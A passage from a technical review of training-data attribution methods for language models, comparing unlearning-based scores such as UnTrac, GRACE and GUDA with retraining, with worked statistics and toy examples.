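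The best evidence for the unlearning methods is that UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv have positive correlations in all six columns, while every older method has a negative correlation in at least one. On ToxiGen, UnTrac reaches about 0.4 with both equal and unequal sizes, and most older methods are close to zero or negative.

Other methods beat UnTrac in some settings. On TruthfulQA with equal dataset sizes, TracIn scores 0.59 and UnTrac 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across UnTrac's four runs. On WinoBias with unequal dataset sizes, the Arnoldi influence function scores highest at 0.58, and UnTrac-Inv scores lower than even GradDot.

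Even where UnTrac matches retraining better than the other methods do, the agreement is often modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an estimate with a correlation of 0.42 ranks about 64% of pairs of corpora in the right order, and one with a correlation of 0.81 ranks about 80% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who removed the corpus with the highest UnTrac score could therefore easily remove the wrong one.

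The ToxiGen results probably overstate how well the unlearning methods work, because Isonuma and Titov chose the unlearning settings on that test set. Without the two ToxiGen columns, the unlearning methods still lead, but by less. UnTrac averages 0.46 and UnTrac-Inv 0.51, compared with 0.27 for GradCos, the best older method. The synthetic tasks also support the chosen settings, which worked there on a different model with no change except a switch to Adafactor to save memory.

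The comparison also depends on how well the older methods were implemented. Isonuma and Titov estimated the Hessian from only 256 training examples and didn't test EK-FAC, an approximation that uses the network's layer structure. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on GPT-2 small, which is about the same size as OPT-125M. Li, Le and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of the training data and measured how well each method predicted the models' losses. The average Spearman correlation was 0.06 for GradDot on compressed gradients and 0.39 for EK-FAC. UnTrac's advantage over the two influence functions in the table may therefore not extend to better approximations.

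### Pearson and Spearman correlations

An appendix to Isonuma and Titov's paper repeats the comparison with Spearman correlation. They report the same overall tendency, and the averages over the six columns are similar, at 0.41 for UnTrac and 0.39 for UnTrac-Inv, with TracIn and GradCos next at 0.19. But some of the individual comparisons change:

| Test set | Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
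| ToxiGen, equal sizes | UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| | UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| | TracIn | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| WinoBias, unequal sizes | UnTrac | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| | GradCos | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| | Influence function (Arnoldi) | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA, unequal sizes | UnTrac | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| | UnTrac-Inv | 0.36 | 0.27 |

On ToxiGen with equal-sized corpora, UnTrac-Inv falls from second place to well below TracIn. Pile-CC and BookCorpus had much more influence on the toxic sentences than the other six corpora, so a method can get a fairly high Pearson correlation by giving those two high scores. UnTrac-Inv probably did this while ordering the other six poorly. Its estimates may be good enough for a developer to find the main source of toxicity, but not to rank all the corpora.

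On WinoBias with unequal sizes, UnTrac's correlation falls by almost half, leaving it far behind GradCos and the Arnoldi influence function.

Isonuma and Titov suggest that older methods do well on WinoBias and TruthfulQA because the corpora differ little in their true influence there and the older methods give them similar scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because both kinds of correlation ignore how far apart the scores are. A method that gives all the corpora similar scores still has to put them in roughly the right order to get a high correlation.

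### The number of corpora

A correlation computed from only eight corpora is very uncertain. If 0.42 were a single Pearson correlation across eight independent points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.40 to 0.87. For UnTrac-Inv's 0.81 on WinoBias, the interval would run from 0.25 to 0.96.

Isonuma and Titov acknowledge that eight corpora are too few for a statistically significant correlation. They therefore split ToxiGen into 13 subsets, WinoBias into 4 and TruthfulQA into 9, calculated the correlation for each subset, and averaged the correlations. The average depends less on particular test sentences. But all the subsets use the same eight corpora and the same retrained models, so splitting the test sets can't show whether the method would work as well on other corpora.

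The standard deviations in the paper leave out this uncertainty too. UnTrac's standard deviation on ToxiGen is 0.06, but it measures only how much the result changes with a different sample of text from the same corpora. The six columns aren't independent tests, since the three test sets share their trained models.

In their abstract, Isonuma and Titov describe their methods as much more accurate than existing ones, but they don't claim that the methods are ready for immediate practical use. They call for more comparisons with retraining across different settings and tasks.

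### Optimiser and learning rate

Isonuma and Titov measured how the results depend on the unlearning settings, using ToxiGen and corpora of equal size. The table shows Pearson correlations with retraining. The rows for other optimisers use the standard learning rate of 0.00005.

| Setting | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Plain ascent with momentum | −0.24 | −0.10 |
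| RMSProp | 0.42 | −0.23 |
| Adafactor | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.000005 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.00005 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.0005 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Plain gradient ascent has the clearest mathematical connection to the older methods and to UnTrac-Inv, but its correlation with retraining is −0.15, close to GradDot's −0.12 on the same data. As suggested earlier, plain ascent may have barely moved the model at this learning rate, which would make its scores almost the same as GradDot's. Isonuma and Titov report a range of learning rates only for Adam, so their results don't show whether plain ascent would work with larger steps.

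With Adam, UnTrac tolerates learning rates up to ten times the chosen one. At lower rates it becomes unreliable, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 across the four runs. UnTrac-Inv is much more sensitive. Doubling its learning rate lowers the correlation from 0.38 to 0.14. Isonuma and Titov attribute this to the gap between the two methods, which grows as unlearning proceeds, and faster at higher learning rates.

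UnTrac also works with very different batch sizes. A pass over 10,000 sequences takes 10,000 steps with one sequence per batch and about 40 steps with 256. The correlation with retraining became high and stable in both cases, which is reassuring because the score has no natural stopping point. But the success with about 40 steps makes the failure at low learning rates harder to explain. With Adam, each step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so 40 steps at the standard rate can change it by about 0.002. The failing run took 10,000 steps at a tenth of that rate and could have changed it by about 0.05. Single sequences give noisy gradients, so perhaps many of its steps cancelled out.

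UnTrac is less sensitive to its settings than UnTrac-Inv, which is a considerable advantage for a developer with no retraining results. However, all these tests used the same corpora and the same 125-million-parameter model.

### Noise in retraining

Retraining results are also uncertain because the initial parameters and batches are random, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* points out. A number called a seed determines these random choices. If a developer retrains without Wikipedia using a new seed and the loss on toxic sentences rises, part of the rise may come from the new seed.

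Isonuma and Titov describe training one model for each corpus left out and don't mention averaging over seeds. Their four runs in the pretraining experiment use different text for the estimates but the same retrained models. Each ground-truth score may therefore partly reflect random variation in a single training run.

This noise limits the correlation that even a perfect estimate could reach. Noise in the original model shifts all eight scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the correlation, but each of the eight retrained models adds its own noise. If the standard deviation of this noise equals that of the true influences, the expected correlation between the true and measured influences is about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Averaging each retrained model's loss over four seeds would raise this to about 0.89.

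A correlation of 0.42 could partly reflect noisy retraining results. Noise should matter most for TruthfulQA and WinoBias, where the corpora differ least in their influence. But the highest correlations in the experiment are on WinoBias with equal sizes, so noise probably didn't dominate the results there.

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times to get a stable ground truth. They used 1,024 training sequences from Wikipedia and selected 50 at random to leave out one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one copy of the model on all the data and one copy without each selected sequence, or 51 runs per seed. Runs with the same seed shared their initial parameters and batches, apart from the missing sequence, so that much of the noise would cancel.

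They then averaged the change in loss over the seeds for each of 487 test passages. LoRIF's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.40 with these averages, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients. The scores were also averaged over the 50 models trained on all the data, which a developer with a single finished model couldn't do. Even with this averaging, the agreement was about as modest as UnTrac's, although UnTrac estimates the effect of a whole corpus rather than one sequence.

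The 2,550 runs were short, at 384 steps each. Together they processed about 4 billion tokens, the same number as 12 of Isonuma and Titov's pretraining runs. Using 50 seeds for the eight-corpus experiment would take 450 full pretraining runs for each choice of corpus sizes.

A whole corpus should need fewer seeds than a single sequence because removing it has a larger effect. In another experiment, for each of ten test passages, Li and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 1% of about 233,000 training sequences and used only three seeds. The perplexity of the passages, which is e raised to the average loss per token, rose by about 2.9. Removing the lowest-scoring 1% lowered it by about 0.7. They fixed the number of passes over the data instead of the number of training steps, so part of any rise came from shorter training.

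Randomness in training also affects the estimates. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK give inconsistent scores when the training data are shuffled. In one example, a training sample got a high score when it appeared early in training and a much lower one when it appeared later. The paper proposes defining influence by a sample's effect on the distribution of training outcomes instead of its effect in a single run.

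UnTrac starts from one finished model, so its scores may partly reflect that model's particular training run. Retraining with many seeds measures a corpus's average effect on models trained in the same way. The two results could differ even if both were exact. Which one is more useful depends on whether a developer wants to know the corpus's influence on that one model or its average influence.

### Larger models

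No one appears to have published a comparison of UnTrac with retraining on a larger pretrained language model. The closest later work on language models, by Berdoz and colleagues, used small models and checked only four generated texts against retraining.

Recent benchmarks don't include UnTrac. Jiao and colleagues tested GradDot, EK-FAC and several newer methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic examples and tracing facts, and no method was best at all three. In some applications, simpler tools such as a language model used as a classifier matched or beat the attribution methods. A developer who only wants to find toxic text may therefore not need attribution, although a classifier doesn't show which text affected the model.

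For large models, researchers use substitutes for retraining. Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters, but evaluated it with a signed version of the tail-patch measure instead of retraining. Among all the gradient-based methods they tried on GPT-2 small, those that scored higher on this measure also agreed more closely with retraining. The measure may be a reasonable substitute for ranking those methods, but nobody has shown that this holds for UnTrac.

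There is better evidence that the true influence of data is similar in small and large models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with between 40 million and 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and the other four from automatic selection methods. They compared the losses of small and large models on six test sets. Across the ten training sets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model were highly correlated with those of the largest model, although training the small model took 175 times less computation.

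The correlations held even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance. They were weaker on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models. They also varied more for individual questions than for whole test sets, which matters to a developer who wants to explain one answer.

These results suggest that, instead of using unlearning, a developer could retrain a small model without each corpus and assume that the ranking carries over to the large one. Training nine small models, each with 1/175 of the large model's training computation, would take about 5% of that computation in total. In Isonuma and Titov's experiment, UnTrac processed a quarter as many sequences as the original training run. This share would be smaller for a longer training run if the samples stayed the same size.

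The small models would need to preserve a ranking of more similar training sets than the ones Khaddaj and colleagues tested. Those training sets differed greatly, whereas two mixtures that each leave out one of eight corpora share most of their text. The study also didn't test toxic sentences. Its attribution experiments used image classifiers, where TRAK scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the losses of a large ImageNet classifier almost as well as scores from the large model itself, though the correlations were low, at 0.19 for the smaller models and 0.21 for the large one.

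UnTrac's accuracy may differ between small and large models even if the true ranking of corpora is the same in both. Khaddaj and colleagues retrained models at every size and didn't use unlearning. A larger model might need a different learning rate, or ascent might do more or less general damage to it. Checking UnTrac's accuracy on a larger model would require at least one set of retrained models at that size.

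## What changes when the rest of the model is protected during unlearning?

UnTrac's updates raise the loss on one corpus without limiting the loss on other data, so general damage to the model can inflate the scores. Several methods therefore protect the rest of the model, usually by training on other data during unlearning or by penalising changes in the model's predictions on that data.

### Collapse under plain ascent

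Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the most severe form of this damage catastrophic collapse. They studied it with TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all the biographies and then tries to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can't have read about them earlier. Fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining biographies therefore shows what the unlearned model should be like, and it takes little compute. When Zhang and colleagues unlearned ten authors by plain ascent, the model briefly moved closer to this retrained copy and then away from it, like the overshoot in the one-parameter example. Its general performance quickly fell to zero, and its answers became gibberish.

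Their remedy, NPO, weakens the updates as a text becomes less likely. For a text with probability p under the current model and p₀ under the original one, training minimises

(2/β) log[1 + (p/p₀)^β]

where β is a positive constant. The resulting update is the plain ascent update multiplied by

w = 2(p/p₀)^β / [1 + (p/p₀)^β]

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO behaves like plain gradient ascent. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 once the text is ten times less likely than it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model collapses exponentially more slowly with NPO than with plain gradient ascent.

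Slower updates delay the damage but don't repair it, so Zhang and colleagues also combined NPO with ordinary training on the biographies the model was supposed to keep. With their methods, a model could unlearn half of the authors, whereas earlier methods had difficulty removing a tenth.

### How far the damage spreads

A developer would notice if the model wrote gibberish, but milder damage can also distort an influence score. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far this damage spreads. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and drew 100 forget sets, each with 50 passages on one subject. They unlearned each set separately, then tested the model on the unlearned passages, other passages about the same subject, and passages about other subjects.

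Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, measures the damage. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Doubling the perplexity adds about 0.69 to the average loss per token. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B after plain gradient ascent, along with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages.

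| Text | Perplexity multiplied by | Rise in loss per token | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned passages | 5.20 | 1.65 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 1.34 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 0.88 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Su and colleagues didn't retrain any models, but a model retrained without the fifty passages would presumably predict text on other subjects almost exactly as before, because the passages are a negligible part of the trillions of tokens in Llama's training data. Nearly all of the 0.88 must therefore be damage. It occurred after only about 60 updates at a fifth of UnTrac's learning rate, whereas UnTrac used 10,000 updates per corpus on a much smaller model.

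Accuracy worsened less than perplexity. This can happen if the model becomes less confident in general but still ranks the right answer first. Jang and colleagues preferred benchmarks to perplexity for judging an unlearned model, partly because they doubted that perplexity reflects the model's general ability. Influence scores based on loss include the full effect of any fall in confidence, even if the model still ranks the right answer first.

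Su and colleagues also tried NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own earlier predictions with the unwanted tokens made less likely. Both methods did much less damage but also unlearned less. They multiplied the perplexity of the unlearned passages by 1.05 to 1.65, compared with 5.20 for gradient ascent on Llama and 12.85 on Qwen2.5-7B. A fairer measure is the rise in loss on other text divided by the rise on the unlearned passages. For plain ascent on Llama, this ratio is about 0.54 for other subjects, calculated from the averages in the table.

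The damage also varied between forget sets, so ranking the scores wouldn't remove its effect. With NPO and UNDIAL, unlearning some subjects did more harm to the others, and some subjects were more easily harmed. Su and colleagues could predict much of the variation before unlearning, from features such as the length of the passages and the similarity of their meaning. For ascent on Llama, the predictions explained 82% of the variation in damage on subjects absent from the predictor's training data. A smaller control experiment in the same paper gave a weaker result, a rank correlation of 0.54. The most useful features compared the unlearned text with the test text. A high unlearning score may therefore partly reflect the similarity of two texts, which a developer could measure without unlearning.

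### GRACE

In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) combined unlearning with retraining to find which corpora support abilities such as mathematical reasoning in Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers doubted that adding up the influence of single texts would explain these abilities, because they may depend on many connected texts.

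Meta hasn't released Llama 2's training data, so they used RedPajama, an open replica of the data for the first Llama. Their method, GRACE, works as follows:

1. Sample 2,000 texts from the target corpus. Sample other texts from the rest of RedPajama, and set aside a tenth of them as a held-out set.
2. Run gradient ascent on the target texts.
3. If perplexity on the held-out set rises above its original value, pause the ascent. Train normally on the other texts until perplexity returns to that value, drawing 30,000 new texts for each pause, and then resume the ascent.
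4. Stop when perplexity on the target corpus reaches a chosen endpoint.
5. Run benchmarks on the resulting model and compare its accuracy with the original model's.

The score is the relative change in accuracy:

(accuracy after unlearning − original accuracy) / original accuracy

If accuracy falls from 16.45% to 11.14%, the score is −0.32. A negative score means the corpus helped, which is the opposite of the sign convention for loss.

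Retraining makes GRACE's updates depend on the remaining data, which plain ascent doesn't use, but the rule for when to retrain is crude. In the original one-parameter example, ascent on A at first lowers the loss on B, which doesn't return to its original value until θ = 3. GRACE would start retraining only after that point, and would stop once the loss on B was back at that value. If the ascent went on that long, the copy would hover around θ = 3, where A's score is +4, although the model retrained without A is at θ = 2 and A's true influence is +1.5. GRACE's rule limits the overshoot but doesn't bring the copy to the right place, because it only restores the original loss on the remaining data, and a model retrained without A may have a lower loss.

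The opposite error is also possible. If mathematics texts help a model understand physics, a model retrained without them should be worse at physics. GRACE's retraining texts can include physics texts, and training on the physics texts may hide part of this influence.

Each pause also gives the model training that the original model didn't have. Wei and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing two models that had both trained further. Zhao and colleagues compared the unlearned model directly with the original, so some of the change in accuracy could come from the extra training.

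### The shuffled-text rule

To decide when to stop unlearning, Zhao and colleagues cut each target text into random pieces of one to n tokens and rejoin them in random order. "The derivative of a constant function is zero" might become "is zero function The derivative of a constant". They measure the original model's perplexity on this shuffled text and stop when the perplexity of the model being unlearned reaches the same level on the real text.

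Shuffling keeps the vocabulary of the corpus but destroys most of its meaning. The rule assumes that a model has lost the knowledge in a corpus once it assigns the real text as low a probability as the shuffled version. The rule also gives each corpus its own stopping point, whereas UnTrac uses a fixed number of steps.

However, a corpus is usually easier to predict than shuffled text, even for a model that was never trained on it. Such a model would still have learned English grammar from the rest of its training data, which probably contained many of the same facts. Shuffled text is hard to predict wherever two pieces meet, however much a model has learned about the subject. The rule therefore probably makes the model forget too much.

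Work on other kinds of unlearning supports this concern. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) retrained a financial forecasting model without data from 2020. The retrained model still scored 0.51 on predicting 2020, compared with 0.55 for the original, so making predictions for that year as bad as random noise would not have matched retraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on what should count as unlearning in language models, similarly argues that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to use the relevant information if the remaining data contain it.

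Jang and colleagues' stopping rule instead uses real text that the model hasn't seen as its reference. Zhao and colleagues considered such a rule but rejected it because developers often don't disclose their training data and similar text that a model hasn't seen is hard to find.

Even with suitable text, the result would only be a lower limit. Training on mathematics articles makes a model better at predicting new ones, so a model that had never seen any would probably have a higher perplexity. For most English corpora, the right endpoint should lie between the perplexity of similar unseen text and that of shuffled text. For a corpus that contains all of a model's Hungarian, the right endpoint might be higher than the perplexity of shuffled text.

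The rule could also favour some corpora over others. Code is highly predictable when intact, and shuffling may raise its perplexity by a larger factor than that of ordinary prose. GRACE would then push the model further when unlearning code, which could make code look more influential.

### Unlearning mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested GRACE by making a model unlearn Wikipedia's mathematics articles and measuring its perplexity on nine subjects. The last column is calculated from the other two.

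| Subject | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 | 1.61 |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 0.66 |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 0.35 |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 | 0.21 |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 0.19 |
| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 | 0.14 |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 0.11 |
| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 | 0.08 |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 0.02 |

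Protection seems to have made a large difference. Perplexity on mathematics rose about fivefold, about as much as it did on the unlearned passages in Su and colleagues' experiment with plain ascent. But loss per token rose by only 0.02 on linguistics and 0.11 on history, compared with 0.88 on other subjects under plain ascent. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different models and different amounts of text.

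Zhao and colleagues regard the last four subjects as unaffected and the first five as affected, but there is no clear gap between the two groups. Perplexity rose by 15% on psychology and 21% on economics. All nine subjects became harder to predict even though GRACE kept perplexity on the held-out set near its original level. That set is a random sample of RedPajama, and Wikipedia is only a small part of RedPajama, so perplexity on Wikipedia articles can rise without much effect on the average.

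They also point out that the order matches people's sense of how closely each subject is related to mathematics. But Su and colleagues found that damage from unprotected ascent fades with distance in the same way, so the order alone can't show whether physics depends on mathematics as much as the table suggests. Testing that would require training a model without the mathematics articles and measuring its perplexity on physics.

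### Forty-eight corpora

Zhao and colleagues then unlearned 48 corpora one at a time and ran 31 benchmarks after each. The corpora were six main parts of RedPajama, eight subjects from the preprint server arXiv, 15 programming languages, 17 types of algorithm, and two sets of answers from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, sorted by the number of likes. Their main findings were:

- Mathematical reasoning depended most on good mathematical text and on code, especially algorithms.
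- Writing code depended more on algorithms than on particular programming languages.
- Understanding text depended on books and varied web pages, but also on code.
- Books, GitHub and the Shell programming language had the broadest effects. Unlearning Books lowered 16 kinds of ability by more than the average, and the other two lowered 14 each.
- Some corpora seemed interchangeable. The effects of unlearning economics, quantitative finance and statistics had correlations above 0.95 with one another. Others affected different abilities, such as Wikipedia and the StackExchange answers with fewer likes, with a correlation of −0.58.

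The paper suggests using these results to choose training data, for example by including more books and less of any corpus that largely duplicates another. The paper and its appendices don't compare the results with retraining, and they leave training a model on a revised mixture to future work.

Some of the detailed results are hard to explain as the loss of particular knowledge. The table shows percentage accuracy on five benchmarks. MBPP and HumanEval test writing short Python programs, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, ReCoRD tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

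| Corpus unlearned | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K | ReCoRD | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 12.8 | 16.5 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Python | 0.0 | 0.6 | 14.9 | 7.1 | 74.3 |
| HTML | 0.8 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 74.6 |
| GitHub | 14.4 | 1.2 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 74.3 |
| Sorting algorithms | 8.4 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 21.6 | 73.4 |
| Books | 16.8 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Wikipedia | 17.6 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 0.7 | 74.0 |

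HellaSwag scores hardly change, so GRACE evidently avoided a general collapse. The Python results also make sense. But unlearning HTML almost eliminated correct answers on MBPP while slightly improving HumanEval, and unlearning GitHub did nearly the reverse. Both benchmarks test Python, so a loss of programming knowledge should have lowered both scores. MBPP prompts include a worked example and HumanEval prompts don't, so the model may have stopped answering one kind of prompt in the expected form. Isonuma and Titov tested for this same problem with answer formats. A similar failure could explain why accuracy on ReCoRD fell almost to zero after unlearning either Books or Wikipedia.

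Unlearning each of the 17 types of algorithm also had suspiciously similar effects. Whichever one GRACE unlearned, accuracy on the middle-school questions in RACE, a reading comprehension test, fell from 40.4% to between 28.7% and 33.1%, and accuracy on MBPP fell from 17.0% to between 6.2% and 10.0%. The algorithm corpora all consisted of programming problems written in the same five formats, so the model may have lost something they shared, such as the style of question and answer.

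GPT-4 wrote some of these problems for the study, to bring every type of algorithm up to 2,000 examples, so Llama 2 had never seen them. Unlearning them can show what the model's abilities have in common with such text, but not what the model learned from it.

### GUDA and retrained image models

Murata and colleagues compared GUDA, which makes one unlearned diffusion model per group of images, with retraining, a comparison that GRACE lacks. They trained one model on all of CIFAR-10 and ten more, each with a different class left out, then generated 2,048 images with the full model. For each image, they ranked the ten classes by how much leaving each one out of training lowered the image's estimated log-probability, and checked whether GUDA ranked the same class first.

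The full model skipped one random class in each pass over the data so that it trained on as many images as the other models, which kept the comparison fair. Isonuma and Titov similarly kept the number of training steps fixed.

GUDA's unlearning loss has two terms. One keeps the model's predictions on the remaining images close to the original model's. The other, from an earlier method called ReTrack, replaces gradient ascent. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To forget horses, GUDA adds noise to a picture of a horse and finds the ten remaining images most likely to have produced the same noisy picture. It then trains the model to remove the noise as if the picture had come from one of those images, such as a deer or a dog.

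Gradient ascent only makes the old prediction less likely, whereas ReTrack also gives the model a new one. The exact ReTrack loss equals the loss for training on only the remaining images, plus a constant, so minimising it should move the model towards the retrained one. Murata and colleagues simplify the loss by using only ten neighbours and leaving out a correction factor.

The table compares GUDA with methods that score individual images and combine the scores for each class. It also includes CLIP, a separate model that measures how similar images are. The agreement column gives the share of generated images for which a method and retraining ranked the same class first.

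| Method | Agreement on top class | Spearman correlation | Total time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA with ReTrack | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2 h 2 min |
| GUDA with ESD, another forget loss | 61.9% | 0.241 | 1 h 33 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35 h 24 min |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 | Under 1 min |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 0.258 | 30 h 30 min |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 0.030 | 30 h 58 min |
| Retraining | | | 207 h 47 min |

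Both versions of GUDA protect the remaining images in the same way, so the gap of almost 11 points comes from how they forget. ESD pushes predictions away from the unwanted class, which makes it the more similar of the two to gradient ascent. Protection alone therefore didn't make the unlearned models good substitutes for retrained ones.

GUDA's lead over DAS is about 23 images out of 2,048 and may be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is speed, since unlearning took 20 passes over the data and retraining took 2,400. CLIP's result is useful context for these figures because a simple comparison of images can often find the most influential class, which for a generated horse is usually horses. TRAK did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

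The full rankings agreed poorly with retraining, with a Spearman correlation of 0.265. Most of the other nine classes may have so little influence on a given image that their true order is largely noise. The ground truth also relies on a lower bound for the log-probability. When Murata and colleagues used a more direct estimate, agreement on the top class fell to 64.5% for GUDA and 63.9% for DAS.

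GUDA was much less sensitive to its stopping point than plain ascent. Agreement was 61.0% after 10 passes, 72.7% after 20, and still 71.7% after 50. It stayed between 69.9% and 72.9% when the learning rate varied by a factor of 30. The strength of the forget term mattered more. Reducing it to a tenth lowered agreement to 52.0%, and someone without retrained models might not know which strength to choose.

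A second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a large image generator, fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles. In a test on 16 of the styles, GUDA identified the most influential style for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for CLIP and 4.7% for Wang and colleagues' method of unlearning the generated image. GUDA was about five times faster than retraining, a smaller speedup because retraining repeated only the fine-tuning. For the same reason, the retrained models can't be used to measure the influence of similar art in Stable Diffusion's earlier training data.

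### From images to text

Parts of GUDA would be easy to use with a language model. A language model gives the exact log-probability of a text, so the method would not need a lower bound. The term that protects the remaining images also has a direct equivalent, a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues list this penalty among existing unlearning losses.

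ReTrack is harder to adapt to language models. Adding noise to a picture of a horse can produce an image that might have come from a picture of a deer, so the deer can serve as a replacement for the horse. Language models don't learn by removing noise from text, so there is no equally natural way to find a replacement. One option is to train the model on a plausible alternative, such as a different name in place of an author's real one. The alternative would have to resemble what a retrained model would predict, and a bad choice could make the unlearned model a less accurate substitute for the retrained one.

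The accuracy figures don't transfer to language models either. CIFAR-10's classes are distinct and equally large, and its models trained on the data thousands of times, whereas text corpora share vocabulary, facts and sometimes whole documents, and a language model may train on most of them only once. When Murata and colleagues moved 5% of the images in each class to other classes and retrained the models to match, GUDA's agreement on the top class fell by about five points, and web crawls, news and forum posts overlap far more than those altered classes did.

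## Why can an unlearned model differ from one that never saw the data?

Even if unlearning did no general damage, an unlearned model could differ from a retrained one. A retrained model may learn much of what the removed dataset taught from the remaining data, which plain gradient ascent doesn't use. Developers also often train models in stages, and a dataset's effect on the parameters can depend on the stage at which the model learned it.

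### Duplicated data

Suppose the original one-parameter example also includes A′, an exact copy of A:

- Loss on A, and also on A′: θ²/2
- Loss on B: (θ − 2)²/2
- Loss on the test text: θ²/2

Training on all three datasets gives θ = 2/3 and a test loss of 0.22. Retraining gives the following results:

| Data removed | θ after retraining | Test loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
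| A and A′ | 2 | 2.00 | +1.78 |

Removing both copies has more than six times the effect of removing one, because A′ still pulls θ towards 0 when only A is removed.

Gradient ascent takes the same steps whether the goal is to remove A alone or both A and A′, because the gradient of the loss on A and the gradient of the average loss on the pair are both θ. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 1.1. The score is +0.25 after four steps, which is about right for removing A alone, and +1.59 after eleven, which is closer to the result of removing both. Adding the two losses instead of averaging them would speed up ascent on the pair, but four steps would still give only +0.73, and Adam's rescaling would mostly remove the speedup.

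Duplicates can also make unlearning rank datasets by influence in the wrong order. Suppose the model has a second parameter, φ, and two more datasets, C with a loss of φ²/2 and D with a loss of (φ − 1.2)²/2. The test loss is now θ²/2 + φ²/2. Training gives φ = 0.6, and retraining without C gives φ = 1.2, so C's influence is +0.54, almost twice A's. But plain ascent gives A a higher score than C after any number of steps, because A has the larger gradient at the start (0.67 compared with 0.6).

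If Pile-CC and OpenWebText2 contained mostly the same pages, both would get low scores from retraining without one corpus at a time, but could get high scores from UnTrac. The high scores would help a developer decide what kind of text to filter out of every corpus, but would mislead one deciding whether to drop a single corpus. Retraining without both would measure their joint influence, but testing every pair of eight corpora would take 28 more training runs.

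Unlearning can still remove too much when it uses the remaining data. The right objective for removing A is the total loss minus the loss on A, which leaves the losses on A′ and B and gives θ = 1. Many methods instead minimise the loss on the remaining data minus the loss on the forget set. In this example, that is the loss on A′ plus the loss on B minus the loss on A. The losses on the two copies cancel, so the model ends up at θ = 2, as if both copies had been removed.

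*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) constructs a small classifier with the same problem. It is trained on 14 points, four of them identical, and the task is to forget two of those four. Retraining without the two leaves the decision boundary where it was, with 11 of the 12 remaining points on the right side. When descent on the remaining points is combined with ascent on the forgotten ones, the two forgotten copies cancel the two that should have been kept. The boundary then moves and misclassifies the kept copies. Further training on the remaining data may not repair this, because the model can stay in the wrong local minimum.

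They also compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones for various forget sets and settings. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The forget set of highly influential images was the hardest to unlearn, and no run showed any sign of success. This is bad for attribution, which mainly deals with influential data.

### Interactions within a group

Influence functions have a different problem with duplicates. They estimate a group's influence by adding up the influence of each example in it. In the example above, they give +0.15 for A and exactly twice that, +0.30, for both copies together, while the true influences are +0.28 and +1.78.

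Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for this. Let δ be the change in the parameters that an influence function predicts when the group is removed, and let g_T and H_T be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the test text. Their estimate is

influence ≈ g_T · δ + ½ δ · H_T δ

The first term is the ordinary influence function. δ is the sum of the changes predicted for each example, so the second term is a sum over pairs of examples. A pair contributes a positive amount if removing one example would change the model in a similar way to removing the other, as with two copies of a text. In logistic regression, two similar examples contribute a positive amount if they have the same label and a negative amount if their labels differ.

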